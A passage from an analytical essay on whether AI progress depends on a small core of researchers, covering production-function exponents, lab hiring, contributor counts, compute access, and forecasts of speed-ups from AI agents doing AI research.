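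The right exponent makes a big difference to the value of a larger workforce. Across the whole American economy, the same method gives about 0.45 for capital, and an AI company that spends most of its money on chips might have something like 0.7. The last column shows how much of the growth in output would come from people, on a logarithmic scale, if a company doubled its staff and quadrupled its compute:

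| Exponent for compute | Effect of doubling people | Effect of doubling compute | Share of growth from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.74 times | 1.15 times | 67% |
| 0.45 | 1.46 times | 1.37 times | 38% |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 1.62 times | 18% |

The exponent of 0.8 isn't an estimate of λ either. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both people and computers always doubles output in the formula. This rules out, by assumption, both crowding and ideas becoming harder to find.

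Douglas and Verstyuk found that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years. The formula predicts that rate if computing power doubles every two years and the number of people stays the same. But the number of people grew. If it had doubled every 20 years, for instance, output should have doubled about every seven. Papers and patents mostly fell short of the formula's predictions in the last decade.

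Benchmark measures doubled much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. The main one is an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 task-dataset pairs. It rises when scores improve, but also when researchers introduce new tests, so it partly measures how busy the field is.

Their inputs are a poor measure of the AI boom. For L, they used the number of Americans whom the census classes as computer scientists or systems analysts, most of whom don't work on AI. Growth in that number slowed after 2000, shortly before AI research took off. For K, they used the computing power of the whole economy and assumed that AI's share of it was constant. They doubt this assumption themselves, because Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

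If AI's computing power had instead doubled every six months from 2010, as the compute used to train leading models did, output under the formula would have doubled every two and a half years with no extra people. The benchmarks show a rate close to that. The formula can therefore match AI's recent progress without any growth in the workforce, even with an exponent of 0.8 on people.

Douglas and Verstyuk also report that the AI winters don't look unusual in their data. If they are right, losing thousands of people made little difference to the field's output, which would support the idea that core researchers keep the field advancing. But their figures before 2000 are ten years apart, and they date the first winter to 1974–1980, so a sharp drop and recovery could have fallen almost entirely between two data points.

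Even perfect counts of AI researchers would not be enough to measure how much they contributed to progress, because, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes, companies improve their systems by increasing compute and labor together. Suppose that staff doubles every year, compute quadruples and output grows 2.3-fold. In a model that multiplies powers of compute and staff, exponents of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for staff fit this growth. Exponents of 0.4 for each fit equally well, as do 0.6 for compute and 0 for staff, which would mean that the new staff contributed nothing.

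The data since 2012 therefore can't show how much of machine learning's progress came from its larger workforce. More years of the same growth wouldn't help, because they would fit all three pairs of exponents equally well. Telling the pairs apart would require data from a period when staff and compute grew at very different rates, or from laboratories that combined them in very different proportions.

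## Do frontier laboratories depend on a few people, and can more staff or AI agents replace them?

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, have twice come close to running that kind of experiment. In 2025 Meta, which already had plenty of compute, spent enormous sums on hiring a few dozen well-known researchers. During 2026, laboratories have put thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to work on their research, which can add labor much faster than anyone can build data centers.

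### What the pay offers show

Meta reportedly offered researchers at rival companies signing bonuses of $100 million, according to *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. The figure came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was trying to keep his staff. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the money wasn't all a signing bonus. The press reported that one researcher in his twenties accepted about $250 million over four years.

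Investors also seem to believe that laboratories depend on a small core of researchers. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion when Meta offered to buy it. He refused, but his co-founder left for Meta. SSI had no product, and its only plan for making money was to do the research first.

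Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organization Forethought, told Transformer that there might be only "double digits" of top researchers behind the biggest innovations. If there are 50 of them among 200,000 people doing AI research, that is one in 4,000. Davidson's estimate is only a guess, and he used it to show how much difference millions of AI systems doing research would make, which sounds more impressive if the present core is tiny.

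High pay reflects what companies believe a researcher is worth, and they may be wrong. Even if they are right, she may still be replaceable. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on compute, and one candidate would make that compute 1% more useful than the next-best candidate would. It is worth paying her up to $200 million a year more, although hiring the other candidate would lose the company only 1% of its effective compute. As companies spend more on chips, small differences between researchers become worth more money, even if the researchers matter no more to progress than before.

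A company may also pay for what a recruit knows about a rival's methods, or because famous researchers attract others. Pay can also be far too low. Nobody offered Sepp Hochreiter a large sum for the work that led to long short-term memory, which he began as a student.

### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta started its hiring campaign after its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. Over the summer, the group recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026).

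By most accounts, Muse Spark was much better than Llama 4, but the campaign hasn't clearly put Meta in the lead. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which combines test results into a single index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first. Release dates and rankings also don't reflect models that a company hasn't released, and Mark Zuckerberg said that month that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

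So the money spent on recruits may have helped Meta catch up, which is easier than leading because the recruits had already seen how other companies did it. Even that is uncertain, because Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, much of it on data centers. Meta might also have improved a lot if it had bought the chips but kept its old staff.

The companies that lost people are more revealing. OpenAI lost Sutskever in May 2024 and John Schulman, another founder, a few months later. Alec Radford, first author on its first two GPT papers, left around the end of that year. By Epoch AI's index, OpenAI still had the best model in December 2024 and again in August 2025. If a few people had been indispensable, OpenAI should have had trouble staying in front.

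However, the effects of such a loss could take years to show. OpenAI listed Sutskever as a contributor to its reasoning model o1, which it released months after he left. When eminent life scientists died, their co-authors' output fell by only 5 to 8%, and a drop of that size would go unnoticed at a company whose compute was growing several-fold a year. The departures are good evidence that no single researcher was keeping OpenAI going, but they can't show whether it would now be further ahead if everyone had stayed.

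### Three authors or three thousand

The number of people credited on landmark papers and model reports has grown enormously:

| Work | Year | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | More than 500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | About 200 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | More than 3,000 |

The longest contributor lists are the best evidence that frontier work now needs many people. One reason is the work of keeping a training run going. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 graphics chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware, according to Meta's report on the model. The model wouldn't exist without the people who do work such as building the software that found each fault and restarted the run, though few of them will change the direction of the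 field.

But the lists don't all cover the same kinds of work. The AlexNet paper reported an idea and an experiment, while the Gemini 2.5 report covers a family of commercial products. The report's contributors include people who worked on safety tests, data and the systems that serve customers. A company can also add names generously, since doing so is free and pleases the staff. The table therefore can't show that having a good idea takes a thousand times as many people as in 2012.

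DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released its reasoning model R1. Its paper on the model lists about 200 contributors, 18 of them as core contributors. A group of 18 is small enough for each member to know what the others are doing, and DeepSeek's size suggests that a company can get close to the frontier without thousands of staff.

DeepSeek did have the advantage of following OpenAI, which had shown four months earlier that reasoning models worked, although it kept most of the details secret. Sutskever told Patel that when one company makes an advance, its rivals scramble and produce something similar after a while. They may not learn the method from a release, but they learn that something different is possible, which he considers valuable information.

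The speed of this copying shows that a method can spread without its inventors. People often use it to argue against the importance of core researchers, but we can infer very little from R1 about how long DeepSeek would have taken to try the same thing if o1 had never existed.

Because rivals can copy methods, a core researcher's pay could also understate her value to the field. Suppose she finds a method two years before anyone else would have, and rivals reproduce it in six months. Her employer gets a six-month lead. The other companies get the method a year and a half earlier than they otherwise would have, and pay her nothing for it.

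### More companies than ideas

Sutskever told Patel that there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit", which he attributes to scaling. He divides recent history into an "age of research" from about 2012 to 2020 and an "age of scaling" from 2020 to 2025. In the second period, companies knew that training a larger network on more data would reliably improve it, so spending money on this was much less risky than paying researchers to look for something new. As a result, he said, everyone started doing the same thing.

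In his account, progress needs both ideas and the means to carry them out, and either can be scarce. In the 1990s, some people had good ideas but could only test them on networks too small to convince anyone. Researchers now have large computers but few good ideas.

If he is right, crowding in machine learning results partly from how companies choose projects. In the earlier example of 100 open questions, researchers who picked at random covered most of them. If nearly everyone picks the same five, another thousand researchers will add very little, however able they are. A funder could then get more from existing researchers by paying some of them to work on other questions.

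The claim that ideas are scarce calls for caution, partly because Sutskever benefits if people believe it. His company's main attraction to investors is that it does research instead of competing on scale. He also declined to describe his own ideas about how models could learn more like people, because companies no longer discuss everything freely. If others are equally secretive, outsiders will see fewer ideas than exist.

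He also predicted in the interview that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". He gave no date and expected models to keep improving for a while, so their steady progress since then doesn't refute him, but it suggests that any shortage of fundamentally new ideas had not slowed measured progress at the frontier by mid-2026.

### Who gets the computers

Access to compute affects who can become a core researcher. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their share of papers at the main AI conferences, while universities ranked between 201 and 500 were crowded out. Companies published more on their own and mostly collaborated with elite universities. Ahmed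 and Wahed called this gap the "compute divide" because it seemed to come from unequal access to computing power.

That study describes the first years of the boom, when a well-equipped university could still train a leading model. The divide has since widened. Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024.

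A laboratory may therefore seem to depend on a small core of people partly because it is short of computing power. Suppose it has 500 equally able researchers, each with one idea worth testing, but can run only 20 large experiments a year. At most 20 of them will have a successful large experiment that year. An outsider who looked only at the successes would wrongly conclude that 4% of the staff had all the talent.

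Sutskever doubts that new ideas need that much compute. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and he pointed out that none of the experiments in the Transformer paper used more than 64, which he thought might equal about two of today's. He argued that SSI's $3 billion was enough, because its larger rivals use much of their compute to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects.

Patel objected that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. He also asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer without testing them at large scale. That is a good question because the Transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale. A small laboratory could have found that the Transformer was better, but without a lot of compute it could only have guessed how much better.

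### Nine hundred times the labor

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about an extreme case of adding staff, described in its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In this scenario, thirty AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has the same skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labor, while its compute for experiments keeps growing at the usual rate.

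The researchers gave very different estimates of how quickly the company would then make progress:

| Researcher | Years of normal progress, and time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times, then about 3 times |
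| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times, then 5 to 10 times |

Even the most optimistic estimate is far below 900. If a 900-fold rise in labor makes progress 20 times faster, the exponent is about 0.44, and if it makes progress only twice as fast, the exponent is about 0.1. These exponents assume that compute doesn't grow with labor, so they should be lower than the crowding exponent for a field that can buy more equipment as it adds researchers.

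Most of the five thought waiting for experiments would be the main limit. One said there was already a backlog of experiments. Small experiments would speed up the most, because much of the work is writing the code, but some methods only work in large models. One researcher gave the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, which helps GPT-3 but might not have helped GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the idea only on GPT-2 could have wrongly rejected it.

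A larger staff might use the same compute better. The copies could catch mistakes before an experiment began, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and choose more useful experiments. The researchers disagreed about how much this would help. One thought perfect code would speed up experiments by 5%, while two others thought it would make them two to five times as fast. One thought better use of people and chips could speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, while another thought it didn't matter very much.

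Another of the five worried that extra researchers would "create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code, much as Brooks found with human programmers. But one expected a company of AI copies to communicate better than a human company.

The average doesn't mean much because it comes from only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks. Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress, so a broader group might have given lower figures. The interviews also took place before reasoning models existed. They are more useful for explaining why the extra labor would run into limits than for predicting how fast a laboratory would progress.

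### Copies of the best researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also work at Forethought, argued that copies of an AI researcher would not decline in quality as human recruits do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research, but most of them are neither working on the best systems nor close to the limits of human ability. It argues that a company that could copy one excellent researcher might have the equivalent of millions, and could put many of them to work on the best systems.

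This would change the answer to the selection argument. In the imaginary field of 1,000 researchers, the boom achieved much less when only 2% of newcomers could do core-level work. If all of them could, each would add as much as one of the original core researchers, at least until another resource ran out.

But weaker recruits are only one reason extra researchers might add less. Copies of an AI researcher could still duplicate each other's work, perhaps more than people do, because identical programs may tend to choose the same ideas. The first AI researchers might also need a lot of computation. If a program needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, as Forethought acknowledges.

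Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the same scenario into a formula, which amounts to

speed-up = (copies^λ × thinking speed)^α

They set the crowding exponent, λ, at 0.6 and a second exponent, α, which represents how much of software progress depends on thinking rather than on experiments, at 0.5. With these values, 30 times as many copies speed up progress 2.8 times, while thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, because a single fast researcher doesn't duplicate work. The two changes together speed up progress about 15 times.

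If the quality argument were right and perfect copies avoided crowding entirely, λ would be 1 and the speed-up would rise from 15 to 30, still far below 900. In this model, the limit on experiments reduces the benefit of the extra labor by a factor of 30, and crowding reduces it by a further factor of two.

Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for their value of λ, and the value of α is uncertain too. They mention a survey for the AI 2027 forecast in which researchers thought that cutting their compute to a tenth would slow them by 40%. That implies an exponent of about 0.22 for compute, which is much less restrictive than the model's 0.5. But the formula lets extra thinking replace experiments without limit. If some questions can only be answered by training a large model, the actual speed-up could be capped no matter how many copies there are.

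Research judgement may be as scarce as compute. The AI 2027 forecasters expected a fivefold speed-up from agents that match the best human programmers but are worse at choosing what to investigate, and a 417-fold speed-up from agents that match the best researchers in everything. These numbers are speculative, but the difference shows how much the forecasters value knowing which experiment to run.

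### When researchers improve themselves

Unlike human newcomers, AI researchers might make their successors more productive just by publishing papers, because each improvement in software could let the same computers run more AI researchers. Forethought illustrates this feedback loop with a simple model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same hardware. Each further doubling takes more papers, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

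| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling is 3 times as hard | Time | Papers needed if each is 1.5 times as hard | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research effort as the last, and slows down if it takes more. In an earlier study of computer vision, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, which would mean that progress speeds up.

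However, compute was also growing quickly in those years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra compute. Forethought therefore lowered its best guess for fixed hardware from 1–4 doublings to 0.5–2, a range that includes both outcomes. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance of at least three years of progress in a single year, but say that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

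Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, is more skeptical. He told Transformer that automating research effort alone would be useful but wouldn't produce enormous progress. Davidson himself called limited compute the strongest objection to his view. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that AI will become far better than people at writing code, but that software will remain subject to largely the same constraints.

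### What the agents have done so far

The best available figures on real AI research labor come from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. It estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

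The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they do, because one agent might be running a week-long investigation while another renames files. The 26% is a better measure, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may apply too loose a standard for what counts as leading. An outside group would need to check a sample of the projects.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't imply a doubling in the pace of progress. If the human staff do as much as before and Claude's 26% share comes on top, total research work rises by about 35%. With the exponents that Davidson and Houlden chose, that much extra parallel labor would speed up progress by only about 9%, and doubling the pace would take ten times the labor. The true gain in labor is probably larger, because Claude also helps with projects that people lead. But Anthropic's two findings are compatible, and together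 they fit the view that adding labor alone has a limited effect.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the quality of agents' work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS projects to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The result was similar when the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

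Two papers is a very small sample. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of its submissions, so two papers of ordinary human quality would both be rejected about 56% of the time. The original authors may also have been stricter than a conference committee, since they had already decided how their questions should be answered. The study is stronger evidence that agents can now do the engineering than that they can't do the rest of the research.

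For now, though, these agents look more like the ordinary newcomers who join during a boom than like core researchers. They can build and test a great deal, but people still seem to be better at choosing the question and judging the answer. If so, agents may contribute most to breakthroughs by helping the existing core researchers, who could try an idea in an afternoon instead of waiting a month for someone to write the code, provided the laboratory has a free processor to run it.
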